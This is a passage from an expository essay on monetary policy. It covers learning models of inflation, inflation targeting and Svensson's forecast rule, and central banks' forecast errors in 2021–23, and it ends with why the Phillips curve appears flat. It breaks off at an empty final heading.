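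In one of Sargent and Söderström's simulations, which ran for 1,000 periods, inflation started near 5%, dropped almost to zero, stayed there for a long time, and slowly climbed back before dropping again. The drops were sudden even though neither the government's goals nor its methods had changed. A small random shock started each drop, and the government's response caused most of it.

These escapes don't last because the government learns what *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) calls "too strong a version" of the natural-rate hypothesis. The government concludes that inflation has no effect on unemployment, whereas in the model surprise inflation does have one. When inflation has been near zero for a while, surprises account for almost all the movement left in the data. As the memory of the disinflation fades, the government refits its model, estimates the short-run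 effect correctly, and makes worse policy by trying to exploit it.

### Comparing the model with history

Sargent and Söderström fed American data into the model and found that the inflation it recommended fit actual inflation poorly. When the model predicted unemployment from inflation, it did not match even the rise in inflation up to 1970. When it predicted inflation from unemployment, it matched some of that rise but then recommended less inflation than occurred over the next 15 years.

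They count these misses in the model's favour, because an economist who kept refitting in the late 1970s would have told the Fed to reduce inflation. This is useful evidence about the advice the method would have produced, but weaker evidence that the Fed was using the method, since inflation would then have been lower for most of the decade.

Two later studies estimated policymakers' beliefs along with the rest of the economy. In *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, Sargent, Williams and Zha again assume a government that leaves expected inflation out of its Phillips curve. The constant term and past values of inflation and unemployment can substitute for expected inflation, so the government may have no statistical sign that its equation is wrong. They found that policymakers go wrong only after large shocks, and that shocks in the 1970s distorted the government's estimate of the trade-off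 between inflation and unemployment, which led it to accept much higher inflation. As new data arrived, its beliefs changed enough by the early 1980s to account for the disinflation under Paul Volcker.

Primiceri (2005), in *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, also models policymakers who learn over time and choose the best policy given their current beliefs. He estimated the model by likelihood methods, which find the values that make the observed data most probable. In his account, long periods of high inflation occur when policymakers both underestimate the natural rate of unemployment, so they stimulate the economy too much, and underestimate how persistent inflation is, so they wait for it to fade. A central bank that thinks half of any inflation disappears within a year will expect 8% inflation to fall to 4% next year without any action. If 90% of it carries over, inflation will be 7.2%.

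Primiceri reports that the model accounts well for inflation, unemployment, policy and policymakers' beliefs. But refitting leads to a different outcome than in Sargent's model, where it takes the government to high inflation and the government needs luck to escape. The self-confirming equilibrium in *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* has low inflation, so the 1970s were a long mistake that better estimates eventually corrected. The two models have very different implications for how safe it is to rely on refitting, but it is hard to say which is right because both are consistent with inflation rising and falling once, and the American data contain only one such episode.

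The beliefs in these studies come from estimated models. Romer and Romer (2002), in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, use narrative evidence instead and also conclude that the large changes in policy came mostly from changes in beliefs about the economy. Later in the 1970s, policymakers doubted that unemployment and idle factories would do much to lower inflation, so they tried wage and price controls. After 1979 they believed that the natural rate was fairly high, that some slack was necessary, and that inflation was costly. This history fits reasonably well with the idea that policymakers changed their beliefs by re-estimating their models, but they could have reached much the same beliefs by reading Friedman or living through ten years of inflation.

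### Rival explanations

Some economists attribute this history to something other than a mistaken belief in the Phillips curve. Athanasios Orphanides argued that the Fed's main problem was bad measurement. It greatly overestimated spare capacity in the 1970s, so it kept stimulating an economy that had little room to grow.

A footnote to Gordon's 1970 paper provides some support for this. The President's Council of Economic Advisers was then measuring the economy's potential output at an unemployment rate of 3.8%. Gordon's history puts the natural rate in 1963 at between 5.5% and 6%. If the natural rate was still 5.5% and γ was 0.5, a government that aimed for 3.8% would have added 0.85 percentage points to inflation every year while believing that its policy was neutral. Primiceri's model includes this error too, so the two explanations overlap. But a policymaker could make Orphanides's mistake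 while fully accepting Friedman's theory.

Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler blamed the Fed for the inflation, arguing that before 1979 it raised interest rates by less than the rise in expected inflation. Beyer and colleagues' estimates for the United States broadly support this. Orphanides disagreed. Using the figures the Fed had at the time instead of later revisions, he found that it had responded strongly to its inflation forecasts before 1979 as well.

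A central bank that expects inflation to fade by itself, or doubts that slack can reduce it, has reason to respond weakly. The beliefs that Primiceri and the Romers describe may therefore explain the weak response that Clarida, Galí and Gertler estimated.

Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, who also co-wrote *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, raised a more serious challenge. They compared models that allowed the Fed's behaviour to change with models that allowed only the size of the shocks to change, and the second kind fitted the data best. The policy changes they could detect were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation. If they are right, neither re-estimating the model nor changing the policy regime had much effect on inflation. One reason for doubt is that if the Fed misjudged the natural rate for years, such a model could count the effects of that error as unusual policy shocks.

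Gordon, in *Friedman and Phelps on the Phillips Curve*, emphasises shocks to oil and food prices. When these prices rise, inflation rises too, and unless total spending grows to match, output falls and unemployment rises. Inflation and unemployment therefore increased together in the mid-1970s. In an equation containing only unemployment and past inflation, this would look like a failure of the curve. Gordon's own Phillips curve includes such shocks, and he finds that it explains postwar American inflation well, including the peaks of the 1970s.

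Supply shocks probably explain much of the timing of inflation, but they had less to do with its rise before 1970. Germany also had to import expensive oil, yet its prices rose far less than American prices between 1974 and 1989, so policy must account for part of the gap.

### Did refitting end the inflation?

By the mid-1970s many economists who had once found a lasting trade-off no longer believed in one, but inflation didn't peak until 1980. One reason is that, in the same equation, inflation brought no permanent gain in employment with s equal to 1, but reducing it could still raise unemployment for years. With γ at 0.5, reducing inflation from 10% to 4% would require unemployment to be three points above the natural rate for four years. A government could accept the natural rate and still decide that this was too much unemployment. Many economists in the 1970s argued that expectations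 would adjust too slowly to make disinflation worthwhile. Lower inflation is still the better policy in Sargent and Söderström's model, but the model leaves out the elections that a real government faces.

The timing also suggests a deliberate decision. Volcker changed the Fed's procedure only two months after he became chairman, and two months of new data could hardly have changed an estimated Phillips curve. He then kept policy tight through a recession in which unemployment passed 10%. Sargent's model can produce a sudden disinflation from gradual learning, so the speed alone doesn't refute it. But in the model people expect the disinflation, and unemployment hardly rises. The high unemployment of 1982 suggests instead that the public did not believe the Fed at first.

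Refitting the Phillips curve seems to have gradually removed the evidence for a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Without that change, Volcker would have had a harder time defending a severe recession. But refitting doesn't explain why the Fed acted in 1979 rather than 1975, or why it persisted in 1982. Those decisions depended more on a chairman willing to change the regime and a government that let him. Estimates of policymakers' beliefs can't separate these explanations very well, because the Fed would have raised interest rates whether it had learned from refitting or had simply had enough of inflation.

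The distinction affects how long low inflation should last. If refitting ended the inflation, later refits could bring it back. For this reason, Sargent and Söderström wrote that they hoped theirs was "the wrong story" and that policymakers had instead understood the natural rate and committed themselves to low inflation. *Escaping Nash and volatile inflation*, a Bank of England paper built on Sargent's model, considers his gloomy forecast unlikely because the model leaves out the changes in institutions and understanding since then. In 2025, Sargent and Noah Williams applied the model to the inflation that followed the pandemic, as QuantEcon's online lecture *The Lost Conquest* explains. That inflation came about forty years after Volcker's disinflation, by which time a model that discounts old data would have stopped giving much weight to the evidence from it. But the pandemic also affected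 prices in other ways, so the return of inflation does not by itself show that the Fed had forgotten what it learned.

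## Inflation targeting: steering by a forecast of the goal

By 1990 most central banks had given up money targets or paid them little attention. New Zealand then tried committing its central bank to the final goal itself. An agreement of March 1990 required the bank to bring inflation down to between 0 and 2%, and the governor could lose his job if he missed the target. Canada announced inflation targets in February 1991. Britain set a target range of 1–4% in October 1992, a few weeks after currency traders had forced the pound out of Europe's system of linked exchange rates.

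The change turned the proxies from targets into aids for forecasting inflation. While Britain had a £M3 target, officials had to explain each overshoot or change policy in response. With an inflation target, a central bank can use money growth, wages, the exchange rate, business surveys or anything else that helps to predict inflation. If one of these stops helping, the staff can give it less weight or drop it without changing the target.

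Because interest rates affect prices with a delay, a central bank still has to look ahead. Mervyn King, then the Bank of England's chief economist, said in 1994 that under an inflation target "the intermediate target is the expected level of inflation at some future date". The Bank looked about two years ahead. Woodford, in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, names the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as the clearest cases of this method.

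### Svensson's rule

The Swedish economist Lars Svensson worked out what the method implies for interest rates. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, starts from two equations, given here without their random shocks and one outside influence:

inflation next year = π + αy

output gap next year = βy − γ(i − π)

π is this year's inflation and i is the interest rate, so i − π is the real interest rate. The output gap y is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. α measures how strongly the gap moves inflation, β how much of the gap lasts into the next year, and γ how strongly the real interest rate reduces it.

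The interest rate appears only in the second equation. A change in it affects next year's output gap and, through that, inflation the year after. Applying the first equation twice gives

inflation in two years = π + αy + α[βy − γ(i − π)]

The bank wants this to equal its target, π*. Solving for i gives

i = π + (π − π*)/(αγ) + (1 + β)y/γ

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.6 and γ is 1. Inflation is 4%, the target is 2%, and output is 1% above its sustainable level. Then

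i = 4 + 2/0.5 + 1.6 = 9.6

With an interest rate of 9.6%, the real rate is 5.6% and next year's output gap is 0.6 − 5.6 = −5. Inflation rises to 4.5% next year, which the bank can do nothing about, and then falls by 0.5 × 5 to 2%. (The model treats a real rate of zero as neutral. If the neutral rate were 1%, the answer would be 10.6%.)

Current inflation is in the rule because it helps to predict inflation in two years, and any other variable that helped would belong there too. The rule looks like the one John Taylor proposed in 1993, which also sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap, but Taylor fixed the weights in advance. Svensson's weights depend on α, β and γ, so they change whenever economists refit the model. If new data lowered the estimate of α from 0.5 to 0.25, the interest rate in the example would rise from 9.6% to 13.6%, while the target stayed at 2%. Svensson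 thought it better for a bank to commit to the target than to a formula, because committing to a formula requires either great confidence in the model or frequent revisions that are hard to justify in public.

### Why central banks move less

An output gap of −5% is a severe recession, and few central banks would cause one to bring inflation down from 4% to 2%. When Svensson adds a wish to keep output stable, the bank closes only part of the distance to the target:

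two-year forecast − π* = c × (one-year forecast − π*)

c is between 0 and 1, and it is higher the more the bank cares about output. The rule becomes

i = π + (1 − c)(π − π*)/(αγ) + (1 − c + β)y/γ

With c at 0.5, the interest rate in the example is 7.1%. Next year's output gap is −2.5%, and inflation in two years is 3.25%, halfway between the one-year forecast of 4.5% and the target.

Uncertainty about the model is another reason for caution. According to Svensson (1998), in *Inflation Targeting*, it calls for a slower return to target, as does a dislike of abrupt changes in interest rates. The difference between 9.6% and 13.6% above came from one coefficient, so a bank that is unsure of that coefficient will not want to act fully on either figure.

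In practice, nearly all inflation targeters are flexible in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Price Stability (Inflation Targeting) as the Sole Goal of Monetary Policy* examined case studies of New Zealand, Canada, Britain and the euro area and found that central banks had more latitude than some supporters of targeting may have envisioned. They tended to cut interest rates in a downturn even when strict attention to the target might not have justified it.

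### Why a forecast is harder to evade

Under the corset, a British bank could move a loan off its books and so out of £M3, but nobody can do the same with an inflation forecast. A shop that raises its prices has no reason to hide the increase from the people compiling the price index, and relabelling a deposit doesn't change what anyone pays for food. If banks invent an account that makes M1 misleading, forecasters can stop using M1. Governments can lower measured inflation for a while by capping energy bills or cutting sales tax, but forecasters can allow for these measures when the government announces them.

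Svensson added a money demand equation to his model to compare targeting the inflation forecast with targeting money growth. A money target produces the same interest rates only if the bank resets it every year to allow for inflation, output, the previous interest rate and the latest disturbance to money demand. A constant target for money growth gets average inflation right but lets inflation stray further from its target, and for longer. It would be ideal only if money growth contained all the useful information about future inflation and money demand never shifted. Svensson suggested that, by missing its money targets, the Bundesbank may have been following the yearly adjusted version without announcing it.

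The forecast is still a proxy, and it can be wrong. Suppose the bank in the first example sets its rate at 9.6% because it believes α is 0.5, but α is really 0.25. Its two-year forecast is exactly 2%, so everyone watching the forecast will think policy is on target, but inflation will be 3%.

The bank also produces the forecast. Svensson argued that it would be fairer to judge a central bank by its forecast than by actual inflation, because nobody can offset a shock that arrives after the decision. He also showed how public criticism could move a bank's policy closer to the official target. If that target is 2% but the governor privately prefers 3%, and criticism matters to him as much as his own preference, he will choose a policy with a forecast of 2.5%. This works only if the public can see the true forecast, and a governor who wants 3% has a reason to publish a lower one. Svensson acknowledged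 this problem and thought that, until it was solved, any penalty should depend on actual inflation, as in New Zealand.

### Steering by other people's forecasts

In the 1990s several economists proposed that a central bank should adjust policy until private forecasts, or the price of a contract tied to inflation, indicated inflation at the target. Using outside forecasts would keep the bank from steering by overly favorable forecasts of its own. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that the idea involves a circularity.

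A much simpler example than their model shows the problem. Suppose that

inflation in two years = 2 + s − 0.5r

where s is a shock that private forecasters can see but the central bank can't, and r is the number of points by which the bank raises its interest rate. The target is 2%. For each point by which the private forecast exceeds 2%, the bank raises its rate by k points. The forecasters know this and allow for it, so

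forecast = 2 + s/(1 + 0.5k)

If s is 2, the bank needs to raise its rate by 4 points. The table shows what happens as it responds more strongly.

| Response to each point (k) | Private forecast | Rise in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 3.60 |
| 198 | 2.02 | 3.96 |

The bank never quite raises the rate to 4, because the forecast would then be exactly 2% and the bank would have had no reason to raise the rate at all. The last row is also dangerous, because an unnoticed error of 0.1 points in the published forecast would move the interest rate by nearly 20 points.

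The private forecast is accurate in every row, but it loses information about the shock, much as you can learn little about the weather from the temperature inside a house with a good thermostat. In their fuller model, Bernanke and Woodford found that strict targeting of private forecasts usually has no equilibrium, meaning that no set of beliefs is consistent with the policy those beliefs would produce. Looser rules based on private forecasts often have several equilibria, so inflation could change just because people expected it to. They concluded that a central bank can benefit from private forecasts but must base its decisions on its own explicit model of the economy.

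Bill Woolsey, an economist and blogger who prefers a target for total spending, noted that he was not the first to call this an application of Goodhart's law (Woolsey 2010). It fits Goodhart's own wording well, since nobody is cheating. In *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* (Woolsey 2011), he objects that the argument assumes forecasters know the true model. Neither they nor the central bank knows it, and forecasters disagree, so it makes sense to combine their forecasts. That is a good reason to consult private forecasts, which Bernanke and Woodford don't rule out, but it doesn't help a bank that insists on bringing the combined forecast to exactly 2%.

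A bank that uses its own forecast still has a weaker form of the problem, because some of the data behind the forecast comes from markets that are watching the bank. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, warn that the better a bank becomes at shaping market beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection". They cite the Fed's weekly money announcements as an example of how closely markets follow whatever the central bank follows. Between 1977 and September 1979, the variance of the change in a short-term interest rate around the announcement was 0.0016. In the three years after Volcker began to emphasise money, it was 0.0536, more than thirty times as high.

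Morris and Shin also cite a study of inflation forecasts six to ten years ahead. The forecasts no longer moved with recent inflation in five inflation-targeting countries, but they still did in the United States and the euro area, which had no target of the same kind. Stable expectations are a success for most purposes, because people who expect 2% whatever happens will not build a temporary burst of inflation into wages. But they are useless as an early warning. Morris and Shin make a reasonable case that a central bank has to trade stable expectations against informative ones, though most central bankers would choose stability.

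### Did the targets lower inflation?

Inflation fell in all the countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s, and at first the targets got much of the credit. Ball and Sheridan questioned this. Their study covered twenty developed countries, seven of which had adopted targets, according to the NBER's summary, *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2003).

The targeters had mostly started with higher inflation, and countries with unusually high inflation tend to improve whatever they do. Ball and Sheridan compare this to height. Short people tend to have children taller than themselves, without any treatment. The way to allow for this is to estimate something like

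change in inflation = a + b × (1 if the country adopted a target, otherwise 0) + d × starting inflation

Suppose inflation ends up at 2.5% in every country. It has then fallen by 5.5 points in a country with a target that started at 8%, and by 1.5 points in one without a target that started at 4%. A simple comparison would attribute the 4-point difference to the target, but the equation attributes all of it to starting inflation and gives an estimate of zero for b.

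After controlling for starting conditions, Ball and Sheridan found no evidence that targeting had improved inflation, output or interest rates on average. Geraats replied that the test covers too few countries to support this conclusion, and her simulations suggest that it would often miss a real benefit even if targeting had been highly effective. This criticism is fair, but it leaves the effect of targeting unknown, which is not much help to its supporters. Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel, who are more favourable to targeting, also report that inflation targeters had done no better on inflation than industrial countries without targets, such as Germany and the United States.

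Those two countries complicate the comparison because the Bundesbank, and probably the Fed under Greenspan, already behaved much like inflation targeters. If the control group was already using a similar method, the study tests the effect of announcing a target more than the effect of steering by expected inflation. Even so, a more recent review, *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, concludes that the credit given to targeting "has run ahead of the evidence".

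### The forecasts of 2021–23

For most of the thirty years after 1990, the large inflation targeters faced only modest overshoots, but the pandemic ended that. The table compares the central banks' published forecasts from the spring of 2021 with what happened.

| Central bank | Forecast | Actual | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | about 2, for spring 2023 | 8.4 | 11.1 (October 2022) |
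| European Central Bank | 1.2, for 2022 | 8.4 | 10.6 (October 2022) |
| Federal Reserve | 2.0, for 2022 | 5.9 | 9.1 (June 2022) |

*Percent. The Fed's forecast and outcome use the price index it targets, and its peak uses the better-known consumer price index, which tends to run a little higher.*

Some of this error was unavoidable. No central bank could have been expected to forecast a year earlier that Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022 and energy prices would soar. Svensson's model also includes unavoidable error, because a bank can only aim its forecast at the target, and later shocks can still move inflation away from it.

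But inflation was already above 5% in Britain and about 7% in the United States at the end of 2021, before the invasion. That December the Fed's policymakers still expected only 2.6% for 2022. They thought temporary shortages were raising prices and that inflation would mostly go away without much help. In Primiceri's account, policymakers in the 1970s also underestimated how persistent inflation was. Evasion does not seem to have contributed to either mistake.

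By mid-2024 British inflation was back at 2% and American inflation was about 3%. Unlike the inflation of the 1970s, this one came down without high unemployment in the United States, where the rate had stayed below 4.5%, far below its peak under Volcker. Stable expectations may well explain part of this, but so may the end of the shortages and the fall in energy prices, which would have lowered inflation under almost any policy.

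### A forecast that ends at the target

Fifty years after Goodhart's remark in Sydney, Goodhart and Pradhan (2025) examined the two-year inflation forecasts of the Bank of England, the ECB and the Fed in *A snapshot of Central Bank (two-year) forecasting*. A central bank normally sets policy to bring inflation to target in about two years, and it has to believe its policy is right, so its two-year forecast should nearly always be close to the target. Goodhart and Pradhan call the forecasts from 2001 to 2023 "patently inaccurate" and argue that many of the faults were present in the earlier years of inflation targeting, well before the pandemic.

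This makes the two-year forecast hard to interpret. A forecast of 2% could mean that the staff have studied the economy and found inflation under control, or equally that the bank intends inflation to be 2% and its model assumes it will succeed. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and after a few years of low inflation the staff may not be able to either.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) argues that a forecast should be judged less by its accuracy than by whether it helps policymakers discuss the outlook, make good decisions and explain them. This is sensible up to a point, since a forecast of high inflation will turn out wrong if it leads the central bank to prevent that inflation. But this standard also makes a bad forecast easier to excuse, and the Bank would have made better decisions in 2021 with a more accurate one.

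### Bernanke's review

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Bernanke to review its forecasting, and published his report in April 2024. He found that the Bank's recent errors were not unusual among central banks, but that much of its software was badly out of date and its main model had serious shortcomings. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, picks out three themes from the review: how hard economic forecasting is, how much central bank forecasts depend on their assumptions, and how important it is to evaluate them. She also tested the Bank's inflation forecasts and found them accurate relative to common benchmarks, even with the large recent errors.

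The assumption about interest rates causes the most confusion. The Bank's main forecast assumed that rates would follow the path that financial markets expected. If the Bank then forecast inflation below 2%, it was hinting that markets expected rates to go too high. In November 2022, markets expected the official rate to peak at about 5.25%, and on that assumption the Bank forecast roughly zero inflation at the end of 2025. The rate did peak at 5.25%, but inflation at the end of 2025 was above 3%. The forecast may have been useful as a hint to markets, but relative to the size of the shocks involved, it was about as wrong as the 2021 forecast had been for 2022.

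Bernanke made twelve recommendations, including that the Bank rely less on one central forecast, publish alternative scenarios, evaluate its errors regularly, and drop its fan charts, which use shaded bands to show the forecast's uncertainty. Problems with the charts were not new. Morris and Shin describe one from May 2005 whose band for growth in early 2005 was too narrow even for the recent past, because revisions moved the official figure to the outer edge of the chart. In response, the Bank gave the next chart a much wider base.

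The Bank accepted the recommendations and has been carrying them out in stages. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. This should make it harder for policymakers to overlook the possibility that high inflation will last, a serious error they made in 2021. Publishing the scenarios doesn't show policymakers how likely each one is, and they still have to choose a single interest rate.

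Forecasting may have become somewhat easier since then. Central Banking's *Central banks predict growth more accurately than inflation* (2026) reports a survey of 31 central bank economics departments, in which just under half rated their 2025 inflation errors as roughly in line with the historical average. More of the rest reported smaller errors than larger ones. However, the departments were rating themselves against their own past, just after the worst forecasting years in decades.

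### The Federal Reserve's two revisions

The Fed was late to adopt inflation targeting. According to a Cato Institute article on the Fed's framework, serious discussions began in the mid-1990s, but some officials wanted to keep their discretion, and others worried that an inflation target would weaken the Fed's commitment to its other goals. The Fed adopted a 2% goal in January 2012, in a statement that it reviews every January.

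American inflation was below 2% for most of the next eight years, and in August 2020 the Fed responded by changing the statement. After a period of inflation below 2%, it would now aim for moderately above 2% for some time, to bring the average closer to the goal. It would also respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level instead of deviations in either direction, so a strong job market would not by itself be a reason to raise interest rates. Both changes suited an economy in which low unemployment no longer seemed to push up inflation.

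Inflation passed 2% about seven months later. The Fed did not raise interest rates until March 2022, when consumer prices were rising by about 8% a year. It is hard to know how much the new statement contributed to the delay. The Bank of England and the ECB had no such commitment and made forecasting errors at least as large, which suggests that the belief that inflation was temporary mattered more. But the Fed had also promised to keep rates near zero until the economy reached maximum employment, which made it more awkward to raise them sooner.

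In August 2025 the Fed revised the statement again, keeping the 2% goal but dropping the plan to make up for past low inflation and the word "shortfalls". The new statement puts more emphasis on keeping expectations stable and aims to work in a wide range of economic conditions. The 2020 version had been refitted to the conditions of the 2010s, when the main worry was that inflation was too low. Those conditions ended within a year of its adoption.

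Central banks have kept the 2% goal through all of this, although inflation has returned to it more slowly than the forecasts implied. The Nightly's opinion piece *Why central banks should overhaul inflation targets instead of ditching them* notes that inflation in the United States and Britain has been slightly above target for years. It supports a proposal by Kristin Forbes, an economist at MIT and former Bank of England policymaker, that a central bank should give a fairly clear date for returning to target after a long period off it. A two-year forecast does not set such a date, because the two years restart with each new forecast.

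## The flat Phillips curve after 1990: control that hides the relationship

While central banks were learning to set policy using inflation forecasts, one of the main relations behind those forecasts seemed to stop holding. According to the Phillips curve, high unemployment should lower inflation. In the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, American unemployment rose about as high as it had under Volcker, but inflation fell much less. In the late 2010s, unemployment fell to its lowest level in 50 years, and inflation barely rose. Economists called these episodes the missing disinflation and the missing reinflation, and some concluded that the curve had disappeared.

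*The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) starts from James Stock and Mark Watson's estimates of the change. From 1960 to 1983, each point of unemployment above the natural rate was associated with a fall in inflation of 0.67 points a year. From 2000 to early 2019, the figure was 0.03. Three points of extra unemployment would lower inflation by two points in one year at the first rate, but would take more than twenty years to do so at the second.

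A central bank that believed the second figure would see little danger in a tight labour market. But the relation might still have existed and become hard to detect because policy had improved.

### Friedman's thermostat

Economists know this second possibility as Milton Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation afterwards to the same room with a reasonably good one. He was praising the Fed and didn't discuss how better control would affect the statistics, but his figures illustrate the effect. Velocity climbed to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and was back on trend by 2003. Money grew by 3.2% a year while velocity was rising and by 7.5% a year while it was falling, and inflation stayed low throughout. Anyone who compared money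 growth with inflation over those years would have thought money had no effect on prices.

Friedman thought the Fed had kept inflation low by adjusting money to offset velocity. By then the Fed was setting interest rates and paying little attention to money, so much of the adjustment was probably unplanned. Either way, M2's poor record as a predictor in the 1990s is weaker evidence against a link between money and inflation than it looks. The argument doesn't apply to the equations that failed in the 1970s, because inflation wasn't steady then.

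The Canadian economist Nick Rowe drew the statistical lesson using a car instead of a house. A driver adjusts the gas pedal to hold a steady speed over hills that a passenger can't see, so the passenger may conclude that the pedal does nothing.

Recording the hills as well would not let the passenger work out how the pedal affects speed, though Rowe complains, in a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, that people who know far more econometrics than he does believe it would. If the driver is perfect, the pedal and the hills move together exactly, so no statistical method can separate their effects. If he is imperfect, the speed changes only because of things he failed to foresee, which are unrelated to how he set the pedal.

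Rowe's argument covers a driver's errors of foresight, but not slips of the foot. A slip changes the speed for a reason unrelated to the hills, so a passenger who can identify the slips can learn what the pedal does.

Econlib applies similar reasoning to forecasts. Unlike weather forecasters, economists make predictions that can change the outcome. The Fed reads predictions of a recession and tries to prevent it, so economists should be worse at forecasting now than they were 120 years ago.

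### How good policy can reverse the slope

Rowe's driver cares only about speed, while most central banks also care about output. In 2019 Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro, both then at the Bank of England, showed that a bank of this kind can make the Phillips curve appear to slope the wrong way. Their argument in its simplest form starts from

π = κx + u

π is inflation measured from its target, x is the output gap, and u is a cost shock such as dearer oil. κ is the true slope, and it is positive because a boom raises inflation. The bank wants to keep both inflation and the output gap close to zero, so it minimises

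π² + λx²

where λ is now the weight it puts on output. Substituting the first equation into the second and setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives κπ + λx = 0, or

x = −(κ/λ)π

When a cost shock raises inflation, the bank holds output below capacity to offset part of it. Turning the equation round gives π = −(λ/κ)x, so every observation falls on a line that slopes downward. With κ at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the economy produces these figures:

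| Cost shock | Output gap the bank chooses | Inflation relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.4 | 2 | −1 |

An economist who fits a line to these inflation and output data gets a slope of −0.5, as if booms lowered inflation, although the true slope is +0.2. The fitted slope describes how the bank trades inflation against output. If the true slope, κ, doubled to 0.4, the fitted slope would be closer to zero, at −0.25. If κ stayed at 0.2 but the bank cared less about output, with its weight on output, λ, at 0.01, the fitted slope would be −0.05. A strict inflation targeter can therefore make the Phillips curve look almost flat even when output still affects inflation.

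Demand shocks would reveal the true slope, because they move the economy along the curve, but a bank that sees a spending boom coming will raise interest rates and cancel it. Only the shocks that it misses, along with its own mistakes, leave a trace. Suppose that they add an unintended part to the output gap, unrelated to the cost shocks. The fitted slope is then an average of the two slopes:

fitted slope = (−0.5 × D + 0.2 × E) / (D + E)

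D is the variance of the output gaps that the bank chose, and E is the variance of the unintended part. The fitted slope is −0.15 if E equals D, zero if E is 2.5 times D, and about 0.14 if E is ten times D. The estimate becomes more accurate as the bank's mistakes grow relative to the gaps it chooses. We would therefore expect a flat curve from a bank that controls inflation fairly well and makes ordinary mistakes.

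Better statistical methods haven't solved the problem of estimating the curve from national data. In a 2014 review cited by Hazell and colleagues, Mavroeidis, Plagborg-Møller and Stock varied the data, the equation and the period in reasonable ways and got a wide range of slopes centred roughly on zero. They concluded that economists had reached the limit of what they could learn about the curve from national figures.

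### Texas and Illinois

The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset a boom in a single state. Fitzgerald and Nicolini, and later McLeay and Tenreyro, therefore looked for the Phillips curve in regional data. Nakamura (2022), one of Hazell's co-authors, illustrates the method by asking how much inflation falls in Texas relative to Illinois if Texas goes into recession and Illinois doesn't.

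The government published price indexes only for some large cities, so nobody could answer this for every state. Hazell and colleagues built state indexes back to 1978 from the individual prices that government statisticians had collected. They concentrated on things people buy locally, such as restaurant meals. A company that charges the same price for a television everywhere won't cut it because of a recession in Texas, so such prices would show no regional response even if the national curve were steep.

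Their basic equation predicts a state's inflation from its unemployment rate a year earlier. They then removed two other influences:

1. They allowed each state its own average inflation rate, which takes out permanent differences between states.
2. They allowed each quarter its own national level of inflation. This takes out whatever affects all states equally, including the Fed's interest rate, national cost shocks and changes in what people expect inflation to be in the long run.

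A state's own cost shocks could still have distorted the result. To check, they used only the changes in unemployment that they could trace to national demand for what a state produces. An oil boom, for instance, raises demand for restaurant meals in Texas without making the meals harder to produce. The table gives the fall in inflation for each extra percentage point of unemployment.

| Variation in the data | 1978–1990 | 1991–2018 |
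|---|---|---|
| National and state changes together | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Differences between states only | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Differences due to demand for a state's products | 0.42 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the curve nearly disappears after 1990. In the second it becomes about half as steep, and in the third it changes even less. The third row has larger numbers mainly because the changes in demand behind it last longer, and firms look ahead when they set prices. Once the calculation accounts for how long the demand changes last, both methods imply the same underlying slope over the whole period.

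The estimates are imprecise. The 0.42 has a standard error of 0.23, and the fall from 0.20 to 0.09 is not statistically significant, so the slope may have halved or not changed at all. The results still make it hard to believe the fiftyfold flattening implied by the first row.

### What made the early curve look steep

The thermostat argument can explain why the national figures showed almost no slope after 1990. It doesn't explain why they showed such a steep one before, and Hazell and colleagues attribute that mainly to expectations. In their model,

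inflation = long-run expected inflation − ψ × temporary unemployment + cost shocks

where ψ is the slope in the table. A one-point fall in long-run expected inflation lowers inflation today by a full point, even if unemployment doesn't change. Forecasters' long-run expectations fell by about four points between 1981 and 1986, roughly two-thirds of the fall in core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. Unemployment was very high for part of that time, and Volcker's willingness to tolerate it probably helped to convince people that he was serious. An economist with only national figures would credit unemployment with a fall in inflation that came mostly from changed expectations.

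This is Lucas's argument again, since a new policy regime changed what people expected. Long-run expectations barely moved after the 1990s, and the national curve lost the extra steepness that shifting expectations had given it. In the 2022 published version of their paper, Hazell and colleagues attribute most of the stability of inflation between 1990 and 2020 to these steady expectations. They find essentially no missing disinflation, because a curve that was always fairly flat does not imply a large fall in inflation after 2008.

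The regional method can't measure the effect of expectations directly, because it removes everything the states have in common. The two-thirds estimate comes from adding forecasters' surveys to the model and assuming that expectations affect prices one for one. If surveyed forecasters changed their minds faster than the firms that set prices, two-thirds is too high.

### Did the curve flatten anyway?

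Nakamura contrasts this account with an older one, in which Volcker brought inflation down along a steep curve that has since flattened. Some flattening is to be expected, because American firms changed their prices about 40% less often as inflation fell from its early-1980s level, and a firm that reviews its prices once a year responds more slowly to a boom than one that reviews them every few months. Hazell and colleagues think this is consistent with the modest flattening in their estimates.

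Firms change prices less often when inflation is low, so this flattening is partly a result of successful policy, and a central bank can't count on it to last. If the bank assumes the curve is flat and lets inflation rise, firms will review their prices more often and the curve will steepen. Good control therefore weakens the relation as well as hiding it, though regional estimates suggest that hiding accounts for most of the apparent flattening after 1990.

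### What the surge of 2021–23 added

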